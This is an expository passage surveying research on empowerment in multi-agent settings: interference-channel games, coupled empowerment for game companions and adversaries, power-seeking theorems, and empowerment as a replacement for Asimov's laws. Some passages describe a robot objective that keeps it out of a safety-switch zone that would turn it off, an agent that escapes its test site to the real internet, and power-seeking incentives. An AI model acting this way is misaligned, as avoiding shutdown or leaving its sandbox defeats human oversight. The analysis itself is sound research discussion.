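An accurate estimate can also mislead if the agent controls something that doesn't matter. Belikov gives the example of an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because nothing else in its surroundings responds so predictably. In WebArena, one model had a high empowerment estimate in the Reddit domain but did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test site for the real internet, where its clicks led to many different irrelevant pages.

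Belikov proposes making actions use energy and motor control become noisier as energy runs low. The switch would then eventually become less attractive, and the agent would have to leave it to recharge, but this has not yet been tested experimentally. Ji and colleagues instead restrict the outcome variables, as with the inventory in Crafter. This changes only the classifier's input, and the policies still receive the full observation. Ant and AntSoccer differ in purpose only in this restriction, which determines whether the robot heads for the middle of the arena or for the ball. However, the need for a restriction may become clear only afterwards. Song and colleagues could have excluded pages outside the test site, but they didn't know an agent was visiting them until it got a suspiciously high score.

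## What agents do to one another when each maximises its own empowerment

A lone agent loses options only to walls, damage and chance, but in a shared world other agents can also add to its options or reduce them. Salge and colleagues describe three possible outcomes when two agents each maximise their own empowerment: one agent may gain only by reducing the other's empowerment, both may end up with high empowerment, or their strategies may settle into an equilibrium like those in game theory. The outcome depends heavily on the scenario, and several experiments give some idea of which features matter.

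### Another agent in the channel

Let agent $i$ share a world with others. Write $a_{-i}$ for everybody else's actions and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. If the others choose independently of one another in each state $s$, agent $i$ acts through the channel

$$p(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)\Big)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

This is the averaging that earlier gave the channel of a person beside a robot, extended to any number of agents.

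Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Agent A controls one switch and agent B controls the other. If B sets its switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is on half the time whatever A does, so B acts as noise and A has zero bits of control. If B always leaves its switch down, A has 1 bit. B can also be an obstacle, like the robot that parked in front of the person on the grid. B can also be a tool. If B turns on a second lamp whenever A waves, and A can see that lamp, A gains another bit.

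As with the two-button lamp, the coin doesn't lower A's empowerment if A sees how it landed before acting. Belikov expects other agents to lower an agent's empowerment by making the results of its actions less certain, unless they behave very regularly or submissively. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) treated this as a motive for avoiding unpredictable agents. An agent could also try to make its neighbours predictable, which becomes a more serious possibility once agents can alter one another's policies.

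While both agents leave their switches alone, each has 1 bit of potential empowerment over the lamp, because each could change it while the other does nothing. If both start flipping their switches at random, both have zero. Adding up the agents' empowerment can therefore overstate what they could do together.

### Agents as one another's interference

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin assume that every agent might use its options. They model the group as an interference channel, in which the signal each agent sends to its own later state also affects the later states of the others.

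Let $G_{nm}$ measure how strongly the state that agent $n$ senses responds to the actions of agent $m$. Let $S_m$ be the covariance of the actions agent $m$ might take, that is, how widely they vary in each direction. The noise agent $n$ faces is its sensor noise $\Sigma_n$ plus the interference from everyone else:

$$N_n=\Sigma_n+\sum_{m\neq n}G_{nm}S_mG_{nm}^{\top}.$$

Its empowerment in bits is then

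$$\mathcal{E}_n=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\left|G_{nn}S_nG_{nn}^{\top}+N_n\right|}{|N_n|},$$

where the bars denote determinants. Each agent wants the $S_n$ that maximises this value within its power limit, but the best choice depends on what the others choose. Iterative water-filling finds a set of choices that fit together:

1. Approximate the joint dynamics by a linear response around the path the system would follow if nobody acted. This gives every $G_{nm}$.
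2. Give each agent a provisional spread of actions within its power limit.
3. Take one agent, hold the others' spreads fixed and compute the noise it faces. Then divide its power among directions by ordinary water-filling.
4. Do the same for the next agent, and go round until no spread changes noticeably.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its spread while the others keep theirs fixed. Each agent then takes the real action that would lead to the state where its own empowerment is highest if the others did nothing in that step. The computation then starts again.

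In a small example of the iteration, two agents can each push in two directions. Each agent has a total power of 2 to split between the directions, and a sensor noise of 1 in each. Half of the power one agent uses in a direction reaches the other as noise. Agent B starts with all its power in direction 1.

| Update | Noise faced in directions 1 and 2 | Power put into directions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
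| A | 2.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.50 |
| B | 1.25, 1.75 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| A | 1.63, 1.38 | 0.88, 1.13 |
| B | 1.44, 1.56 | 1.06, 0.94 |
| Limit, both | 1.50, 1.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |

At the limit, each agent has 0.74 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if it were alone. If they agreed that A would use only direction 1 and B only direction 2, each would have 0.79 bits. But A could then raise its own empowerment to 0.82 bits by moving some power into direction 2, which would reduce B's to 0.69. B has the same incentive, so both return to 0.74 bits.

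An agent's strength also affects both agents' empowerment. Increasing B's power from 2 to 8 raises B's empowerment from 0.74 to 1.87 bits and lowers A's to 0.42. A's empowerment falls even if B never moves, because the formula treats B's possible actions as noise. The averaged channel for the hallway lamp, by contrast, includes only the actions B takes under its policy.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

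Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent applies torque at its own hinge and senses only its own angle. A pendulum has high empowerment near upright, where a small push greatly changes where it goes next. The agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead. A pendulum counted as up if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon kept the weaker one from rising. The stronger agent's objective doesn't refer to the weaker one, so this domination is a side effect of the stronger agent holding its own best position. When the two had similar torque limits, both could get upright together. They then had high empowerment, though generally less than in the very unequal cases where one agent dominated. Neither agent got upright with a torque limit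 below about 0.5.

In a second series, the right pendulum maximised the left one's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum reached upright over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not have raised itself alone. More torque on the right also widened the range in which a weak left pendulum succeeded. When the right pendulum had maximised its own empowerment, its greater strength had held the weaker pendulum down through the same tendon.

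### A flock that splits in two

The second experiment used 125 agents that move at constant speed across a plane whose edges wrap around. The agents follow a physics model that Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995, in which each agent tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues added a control that lets each agent speed up or slow down its own turning, and measured each agent's empowerment over its own heading.

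Without the added control that maximises each agent's own empowerment, the agents soon all flew the same way. The order parameter, which is 0 when headings cancel out and 1 when they agree, approached 1, while average empowerment fell steadily. With it, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher. The flock first formed thin filaments, then settled into a single band containing two streams that flew in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues think that agents within each stream are closely aligned, so an agent keeps more control over its heading without leaving its neighbours.

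The agents formed streams without being told to, and most of them never influenced one another directly. The average influence between agents less than 1.76 units apart was about 700 times stronger than between agents in the next band of distances.

In a variant with 100 agents, all but one worked to increase a single leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, but the others gave up their own freedom of direction to achieve this. They aligned with one another while the leader flew against them.

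Agents that keep their options open can end up in agreement or opposition, depending on which options their sensors capture. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one that Charlesworth and Turner simulated in 2019, in which each agent maximised the number of different views it could reach. Those agents moved together in a common direction. In both of the systems that Shah and colleagues simulated, the agents know the dynamics exactly, so agents that have to learn about their neighbours might behave differently.

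### Freedom and constraint in a crowd

Two agents can gain from blocking each other's movements. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) describes two agents with rigid L-shaped bodies on an eight-by-eight grid with wrapped edges. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of information about the other's, with some noise. A move failed if it would have made the bodies overlap.

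The agents added to each other's one-step empowerment only when they could both see each other and collide, probably because an agent one can see and block adds options, as the visible, pushable box did. Under those conditions, empowerment rose as the agents saw more of each other. It also rose with body size until the agents were too big to move freely, then fell. Under the formula, being able to block another agent is a gain even if that agent wanted to pass.

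Capdepuy and colleagues also simulated larger groups of agents, in which each agent occupied one cell and sensed how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents had little to sense in a nearly empty world and could not move in a packed one. The agents moved at random, so the experiment measured how the presence of others affected empowerment but did not test whether agents would seek them out.

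In a third experiment, agents did seek empowerment. A thousand of them on a 100 by 100 grid moved towards whatever level of crowding had the highest empowerment in their accumulated statistics. They formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings and pulsing patterns, and every structure eventually gave way to another. Agents gather because a step towards a cluster's edge changes what an agent senses, while a step across empty space does not. However, empowerment in the published run stayed below 0.01 bits, so the structures gave each agent very little control.

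Five years later, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, asked how much agents gain by coordinating. They placed two agents on a line of tiles. The agents moved at the same time and could not share a tile. They then computed how many bits the two agents' actions could jointly put into the world in one step.

| Start | Left or right only | Left, right or stay, independent | Left, right or stay, coordinated |
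|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When two empty tiles separate the agents, each agent's three moves let the pair reach nine arrangements, or 3.17 bits. When they touch, some moves fail and the pair can reach only six, or 2.58 bits. Coordination lets the pair reach those six equally often, but the other three remain out of reach. Adding the action "stay" changes whether coordination helps, so the layout alone does not determine whether two agents will interfere.

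In numerical searches by Capdepuy and colleagues, coordination never more than doubled a pair's total. They also proved that a shared signal doesn't raise the total of new information, meaning information not already in the signal. The signal can still help agents take turns, as a traffic light does, so that neither interferes with the other's moves. They expect empowerment maximisers to start coordinating, or to move apart, because both can raise the rates available to them. Their model covers a single step in which agents see everything and have no memory, so it doesn't show how agents would arrive at such an arrangement. In the water-filling example, following their own interests led the two agents away from a better arrangement.

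### A shared and limited resource

Agents can affect one another without meeting if they live off the same supply. Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, simulated three agents that shared one store of food, which held at most 12 units and regrew at a constant rate. The agents took turns, and on its turn each either ate or idled. Eating used 2 units and left an agent satisfied. A satisfied agent had to keep eating to stay satisfied, and an agent in need died if it failed to eat.

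If all three agents eat every round, they use 6 units. If each eats only every second round, they use 3 and can still survive. Whether an agent benefits from holding back depends on what the others do, and each agent could observe the others only through the food level. Each agent first predicted the effect of its own action as if it were alone, then corrected the prediction with a model of its peers and of regrowth. Guckelsberger and Polani started the agents with different extreme assumptions about their peers. When an expectation turned out wrong, the agent adjusted the probabilities in its model by 0.1.

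Some agents became greedy, others parsimonious, and others mixed the two, much as rational individuals with purpose-designed utility functions would be expected to do. An agent's expectations about the others matter because food left in the store is a future option only if they leave it there too. An agent may therefore hold back, but only to preserve its own future food. The objective gives it no reason to keep a competitor alive, and in this world there is more food for the remaining agents when a competitor dies.

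### Rebuilding the world for one's own body

An agent that changes its environment to increase its own empowerment can also benefit other agents. Salge and Polani (2013), in *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, placed an empowerment maximiser in a small world of blocks, where it built stairs to reach the upper levels. The stairs would remain if the agent left, so a similar agent put in its place would keep the gain. Walking to the centre of a maze, by contrast, helps only the agent that does it. Salge and Polani suggested that a whole group could improve its world by building, like insects making a hive, though their simulation had only one agent.

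In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave the same empowerment objective to three agents with different bodies. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five levels. One agent could climb a single block, one could not climb, and one could fly. All three could pick up, place and destroy blocks. Each agent tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each possible next state, counted the different positions where they ended, and chose the action leading to the state with the highest count.

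After 1,000 turns, the climber had usually dug into the ground and built stairs from the blocks. The flyer had cleared away the earth in the middle, since blocks only got in its way. The agent that could not climb had mostly stayed put, because it could not have got out of a hole.

During these runs, Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment each of the other bodies would have had in the builder's place. In the climber's finished world, both other bodies had fewer options than the climber. Between turns 500 and 600, the half-built structure also suited the flyer, but this advantage disappeared as the climber kept building. The flyer's world suited neither of the others. Only the agent that could not climb had fewer options in its own world, which it left nearly untouched, than the other two bodies would have had there. These figures compare different bodies in the same finished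 world, so they do not show whether building left any of them with fewer options than before.

In another test, lava spread from one corner, and no agent died in about 50 runs. Most often, the agent put down a block and stood on it, sometimes adding bridges to other blocks. The next most common solution was a sealed cave. Some agents stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. If there had been other agents in the world, the dam would have protected everyone behind it, while a one-block island would have saved only its builder. All three solutions follow from the same objective, and which one an agent used depended on random variation in its estimates.

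### Power-seeking by design

If power means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, an agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks power by definition. Better-known theory concerns agents with other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

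*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the central theorem that if the futures open from one state contain a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most probability distributions over reward functions, whatever the discount rate. Here "most" means that among all the versions of a distribution obtained by swapping states around, at least as many favour the first state as favour the second.

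Suppose a corridor forks, with one room on the left and three on the right, and an agent must stay permanently in the room it picks. Each room has a different reward. The best room is on the right in three quarters of the possible arrangements of these rewards, so a patient agent should usually turn right.

The theorem concerns optimal policies in a Markov decision process, a world where the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It holds only if the symmetry exists, and "most reward functions" includes many that no engineer would write or train. The theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular trained system will seek power. The model also has only one decision-maker, so any other agents count as part of the environment.

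An empowerment maximiser at the fork turns right every time, with no averaging over rewards, because the right-hand side offers 1.58 bits and the left-hand side none. If it can wait at the fork, with all four rooms still open, it never enters any of them. Turner and colleagues' agents seek power for what it can get them, and can stop once they have it. An empowerment maximiser has no such stopping point, because its only reward is having options.

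The two measures can also disagree. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises empowerment for using an arbitrary horizon that ignores how much an agent discounts the future. On the five-by-five grid with a horizon of 8, every cell has the same empowerment. But a randomly placed reward is on average 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 from a corner, so an impatient agent would still prefer to start at the centre.

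Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a more ambitious claim: that power-seeking in an ideal reward maximiser is also a direct consequence of empowerment maximisation. Their starting point is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions with a mixture of policies $\zeta$. Hayashi and Takahashi write its "variational empowerment" over $k$ steps as

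$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{var}}=\mathcal{I}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is empowerment and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the subtracted term shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises.

The equation doesn't support the strong reading. When the subtracted term vanishes, a lower bound becomes exact. This can happen when a classifier learns to recognise skills the agent already had, even if the agent hasn't moved to a state with more options. The derivation also treats the probability of actions given their outcome as equal to the probability that the optimal policy assigns to them, but the two generally differ. The convergence result requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses and learning to continue forever, and there are no experiments.

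Hayashi and Takahashi's informal example is more convincing. An agent chooses between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which allows more control. A pure reward maximiser may be indifferent, while an agent with an empowerment bonus prefers the region with more control. This is true because the agent was given the bonus, so the example doesn't show that every highly capable agent has one.

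### When self-interest helps and when it harms

None of these theorems shows whether an agent's power reduces that of others. A climber that builds stairs and a pendulum that pins down its neighbour are both maximising their own empowerment. Whether one agent can harm another depends first on the type of coupling, because even a strong agent can't harm one that its actions don't affect. Once agents are coupled, a large difference in strength favours domination, though the evidence for this is one pair of simulated pendulums and the formula behind them.

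Agents with the same body can all benefit from an improvement that survives use, such as stairs, but they compete for anything that use consumes, such as food. Different bodies reduce competition for food but make it more likely that one agent clears away what another needs. Belikov describes a further possibility, in which agents tacitly divide the world so that each keeps its own controllable niche. This avoids conflict as long as there are enough niches for all of them.

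Harm is most likely when one agent is much stronger, the agents strongly affect each other, and both depend on something that runs out or that the stronger one prefers to remove. A powerful machine working beside a person can easily meet all these conditions. If it maximises only its own empowerment, the person keeps their options only where those options are useful to the machine or it has no reason to interfere.

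## How to reward an agent for another agent's options

A designer who wants a machine to protect people's options can add those people's empowerment to its objective, but must then decide how much weight to give it relative to the machine's own empowerment. The machine must also stay where it can affect those people, or the added term will never change what it does.

Coupled empowerment maximisation addresses both problems. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) developed it in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* for video game companions, which are computer-controlled characters meant to help the player. Most companions follow scripts and make mistakes when a level contains something the scriptwriter didn't foresee. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that needed neither a script nor a model of the player's goals.

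### A weighted sum of three capacities

The companion scores each action $a$ open to it by

$$\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^C\mid a]+\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^P\mid a]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^T\mid a].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^C$ is the companion's own empowerment and $\mathcal{E}^P$ is the player's. $\mathcal{E}^T$ is the transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives. The three $\alpha$s are weights. The player moves first in each round, then the companion, then any enemies, so the calculation runs as follows:

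1. Take one possible action of the companion. Work out how the enemies would respond and which states the player might then face.
2. Compute the player's empowerment in each of those states.
3. Go through every move the player could make next, treating all of them as equally likely. In the states that result, compute the companion's own empowerment and the transfer empowerment.
4. Average each quantity over the states in which it was computed, according to their probability. Multiply the averages by their weights and add them up.
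5. Repeat this for the companion's other actions, and carry out the one with the highest total.

Guckelsberger and colleagues used a horizon of 2 and weights of 0.2 for the companion's empowerment, 0.5 for the player's and 0.3 for transfer empowerment, which they found by trial. One bit of the player's empowerment therefore counts as much as 2.5 bits of the companion's own, and one bit of transfer empowerment counts as much as 1.5.

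Each term prevents a different failure. The two characters' sensors don't overlap. Each character perceives its own position, direction and health, and whatever is nearby, so without the player's term, the companion would have no reason to protect the player. Without the transfer term, the companion would stay in the middle of a room, where it has the most options, while the player walked away. Without its own term, the companion would value its survival only if its death would reduce the player's options within the horizon.

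### The companion in the dungeon

The test game was a small dungeon crawler in which the player fights through rooms and corridors to reach a goal. Every character has health points and can step, shoot in the direction it faces, or idle. Guckelsberger and colleagues gave the companion three duties: to keep the player able to play, to support the player without getting in the way, and to preserve itself so that it could keep helping. They built four situations to test whether the formula would produce this behaviour.

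In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the player's term is highest when the companion either threatens the enemy at close range or steps between them and takes the bullet. The companion shot the enemy as long as the player's term had a weight above zero, regardless of the other two weights. It would have done so even if the enemy had posed no threat to it.

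In another scenario, the player leaves a room through a narrow corridor. A corridor offers few places to go, so the companion's own empowerment is low there. With the standard weights, transfer empowerment made up for the loss and the companion followed. It did so only when the transfer weight was at least 0.3, so the standard value was only just enough.

A companion that stays close may block the player, and the third situation tested this risk. The player's term is low when the companion stands directly in front of, behind or beside the player, so the companion preferred the diagonal cells and went ahead of the player or followed.

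In this situation, the companion also sometimes fled from the player, because it treated all the player's moves as equally likely, including shooting it. To fix this, Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule that removes from the average any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider a rule of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. The rule assumes the player's goodwill without testing for it, so the companion would also trust a player who did mean to shoot it.

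In the last situation, enemies threatened both characters at once. When the player could survive a hit, the companion first escaped its own attacker and let the player take the damage. It then killed the player's enemy and finally its own. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

All this evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues described and filmed what the companion did, but reported no success rates or comparison with a scripted companion. They also chose the weights and added corrections while working on the same situations, and they warn that the weights may not suit another game. They left it to later work to find out whether people would enjoy playing with such a companion.

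The player's goal enters the formula only through the player's sensor, which includes whether the game is running, won or lost. A nearby exit therefore adds an outcome the player can bring about. Otherwise, the companion protects the player's options in general and relies on the player to choose the useful ones.

### Making injuries count

Another fault of the plain formula was that an injury didn't lower the player's empowerment unless death followed within the horizon, because in most games a character with one health point left runs and shoots as well as a healthy one. The companion therefore protected the player only when its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. With a horizon of 2, that meant only when the player had one health point left.

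A longer horizon would help, but it needs much more computation and might make the companion overcautious. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead changed the model with which the companion calculates. Under "health-performance consistency", a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. If $h$ is its health, $h_{\max}$ the maximum, and $s_D$ the state that would follow if it idled, the altered probabilities are

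$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,[s'=s_D],\qquad \gamma=\frac{h}{h_{\max}},$$

where the bracket is 1 if $s'$ is that idle state and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a player on open floor can stay or step in four directions, starts with three health points, and the horizon is 1. The player's empowerment in bits is then:

| Health points left | Plain formula | With health-performance consistency |
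|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each hit now lowers the companion's reward, so the companion defends the player against injury as well as death. By the same reasoning, a companion that could heal the player would be rewarded for doing so, which is relevant to the later question of repair.

The altered probabilities don't match the game, where a wounded player's actions still succeed. The designer has encoded the judgement that injuries are bad as if it were a fact about how the player moves. The adjustment isn't needed for a body that really weakens when hurt, but an injury that causes pain without any loss of ability would still not lower the player's empowerment.

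### The same formula with a minus sign

Changing the sign of the weight on the partner's empowerment turns a helper into an opponent. The robot that parked in front of the person on the five-by-five grid reduced the person's empowerment by 0.24 bits. Parking there lowers the robot's score by 0.12 if the person's weight is 0.5, and raises it by 0.12 if the weight is −0.5. The robot needs no new knowledge to make this switch, because the same calculation finds both the most helpful and the most obstructive action.

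Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016), in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already written the policy with a plus-or-minus sign in front of each partner's empowerment, though without a transfer term. They studied software that makes art or music with people or other programs, and distinguished two kinds of antagonism. One is a temporary constraint that benefits the partner, as when a painting teacher forbids a technique for a week. The other is sabotage, which keeps the constraint in place permanently. A drawing program could act like the teacher by offering only thick brushes, or by showing the canvas in grey so that its partner practised working without colour. A musical robot could sabotage another robot by playing noise over its tune so that listeners couldn't learn it.

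These are predictions for three existing systems, not experimental results. The minus sign doesn't distinguish the teacher from the saboteur either, since both reduce the partner's options now and differ only in when they stop. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to judge how long to keep a constraint in place.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, tested the hostile version in an extended dungeon crawler with lava, turrets and places to recharge health. The adversary's own empowerment had a weight of 0.5, the player's −0.5, and transfer empowerment 0.1, with a horizon of 3. The transfer weight was positive because an adversary has to stay where it can affect its victim. When the researchers changed the levels, the rules or the characters' abilities, the adversary found new ways to obstruct the player without any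 change to its policy. Different weights produced adversaries ranging from opportunists to "super-villains". This study was also qualitative and exploratory.

### Asimov's laws, measured in bits

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes the three terms, previously used in games, as general guidelines for robots that work near people. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, in order of priority: do not harm people or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. A robot can't apply such laws without understanding words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani therefore looked for quantities a robot could compute that would produce roughly the same behaviour.

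| Asimov's law | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people or let them come to harm | The person's empowerment | The robot stands in a laser beam that blocks the person's way, so the person can pass |
| Obey orders | Transfer empowerment from person to robot | The robot stays where it can see the person and copies the person's movements |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment | The robot keeps out of the zone where a safety switch would turn it off |

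The examples come from simple simulations in which Salge and Polani calculated how each quantity varied with the robot's position. In the laser example, blocking the beam adds to the person's options only when the person is close enough to walk past, so the robot has no reason to guard the beam when nobody is near. The person's empowerment falls if the robot stands so close to the person that it gets in the way.

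The safety switch turns the robot off whenever a person comes within a fixed distance, so maximizing the robot's own empowerment favors staying away from people. But at the edge of that zone, a person can control whether the robot keeps moving by stepping forward or back. Transfer empowerment is therefore highest in a ring around the person, where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall. Whether the robot approaches this ring or avoids it depends on how the two terms are weighted.

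In the companion study, transfer empowerment measured the machine's influence on the player. Salge and Polani reverse it to measure the person's influence on the robot. Both directions keep the two agents together, but a robot rewarded for its influence on a person has an incentive to take control away from that person, since two agents can't both fully control the same thing. The reversed measure rewards the robot for being controllable. The robot can also raise its score by reacting reliably to what the person does, whereas in the original direction the person would have to become more predictable to the robot.

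A robot can react reliably to a person without obeying them. If a person can stay still or step in four directions, and a robot copies every move, the person has 2.32 bits of transfer empowerment over the robot's position. A robot that consistently goes left when the person goes right, and forward when the person stands still, also gives the person 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such a code and use it as a set of gestures. That may work for a household robot, but it's a poor substitute for a stop command in an emergency.

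### What the proposal leaves open

Salge and Polani don't claim that these quantities are a complete ethics for robots, and they list several difficulties. The robot has to recognise a person and know what that person can do and perceive. In an empowerment calculation, uncertainty in the robot's model also has the same effect as real randomness in the world, so a robot that understands a person poorly will underestimate that person's options. It could then raise its estimate by steering the person towards situations it can predict.

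The choice of sensors also affects the terms. If the person senses everything the robot senses, the person's own empowerment already includes the transfer empowerment. Salge and Polani separated the two by letting the simulated person and the robot each sense only their own position.

The time horizon is also a problem. A robot with a short time horizon might stop a bullet, but it would also oppose any restriction that reduces a person's options now but increases them later, as many environmental laws do.

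There is also no obvious way to set the weights. A strict ranking like Asimov's would make the robot attend only to the person's empowerment, because some action can nearly always improve it slightly. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on Earth be destroyed. A strict ranking forbids the scratch, even though losing the robots would hurt people far more.

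They conjecture that the problem would disappear with a long enough horizon. A robot that looked far ahead would preserve itself and stay responsive because both increase what people can do later, so it would need only one term, the person's empowerment. Nobody has shown this, and long horizons create another problem. At a horizon of 8, every cell of the five-by-five grid gives the person the same empowerment, so a robot would have no reason to help a person out of a corner.

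Finally, these calculations are open-loop, so they leave out how people and robots react to each other within the horizon. The closed-loop measure of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues includes these reactions when calculating the person's own empowerment, if the robot's policy is known.

### Learning to react to a partner

The companion and the robot calculated with a known model of their world. Transfer empowerment has a different use in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn together by trial and error. Agents that train together often learn to rely on a partner's habits instead of watching what the partner does, and they may fail when those habits change. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) added transfer empowerment to the ordinary reward to encourage agents to react to their partners' actions.

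They measure the channel from one agent's action to another agent's next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s)=\max_{\omega}\, I(A^k_t;\,A^j_{t+1}\mid s).$$

Here $\omega$ is a hypothetical way for agent $k$ to act, used only to compute the maximum. In Salge and Polani's version, the channel ends at the other agent's sensors, so shoving someone counts as influence. When the channel ends at the other agent's action, influence must pass through that agent's perception and decision. During training, a neural network predicts the partner's action from the agent's reaction, which gives a lower bound of the kind used to recognise skills. The agent's policy is trained on the same bound, so the agent learns reactions that reveal the partner's action.

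An earlier method, social influence, rewards the information that actually passes between two agents' actions. A speaker who always says "left", because the target is always on the left, has no social influence on a listener. But the speaker still has transfer empowerment if the listener would have gone right on hearing "right". In principle, a reward for transfer empowerment therefore lets agents settle on a good routine without varying it just to raise their score.

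The experiments used a speaker that knows which landmark is the target and a listener that must move there. In the simple task, there are as many symbols as landmarks, so the speaker can give each landmark a name. The challenging task has six landmarks and five symbols, which favours directions over names. The hard task adds obstacles and hides the landmarks from the listener. The baseline is MADDPG, a standard method that pools all the agents' observations during training. Lower numbers are better throughout:

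| Method | Simple: distance to target | Challenging: distance | Hard: distance | Hard: obstacle hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment clearly helped only in the hard task. In the simple one, it nearly doubled the distance to the target, so the extra reward got in the way of an easy solution. Social influence had the fewest collisions in the hard task but left the listener about twice as far from the target. This comparison isn't quite fair, because social influence trained the agents separately, while transfer empowerment was added to the baseline.

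The listeners' behaviour helps to explain the gain in the hard task. Waiting is usually a mistake while an agent is still learning, and baseline listeners never did it. Listeners trained with transfer empowerment still used the "wait" action, and did so when the speaker sent one particular symbol. When the researchers held each symbol fixed for several steps, these listeners followed it almost perfectly.

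An earlier version of the work, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), reported better results for transfer empowerment. In the simple task, agents trained with it reached the target in 91.1% of episodes, against 92.0% for the baseline. In the version with obstacles, they reached it in 61.1%, against 40.5% for the baseline. The 2020 agents trained for 25,000 episodes, against 10,000 in 2022, which may account for some of the difference between the two versions' results.

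The 2020 paper also tests joint empowerment, the capacity of the channel from all the agents' actions together to the next state. For large groups, it takes less computation than transfer empowerment, which is computed for pairs of agents, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, joint empowerment raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. With transfer empowerment, the success rate was 89.9% and the collision rate was 43.3%. In a driving simulator with three cars, joint empowerment reduced collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. But joint empowerment doesn't measure how control is divided among the agents, so it can be high even if one agent has none.

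Neither paper tested the agents with partners they hadn't trained with. The results show that the added reward can improve cooperation between agents that trained together, but not whether it fixes the brittleness it was meant to address.

### Work since 2025

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a pendulum helped its neighbour upright even though its objective had no transfer term. It didn't need one because a tendon kept the two connected. An agent that can move away from the other isn't guaranteed to stay connected to it.

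*Learning to Choose* (2026) applies the idea to a chain of software agents that chooses a computational method, implements it and runs it. Its "system empowerment" depends on how reliably the choice of method determines the result. It falls when agents misunderstand one another or implement the method incorrectly, even if the choice was good. Like transfer empowerment, it depends on other agents passing a message on accurately, but it measures the whole chain's control over the result rather than one agent's influence on another.

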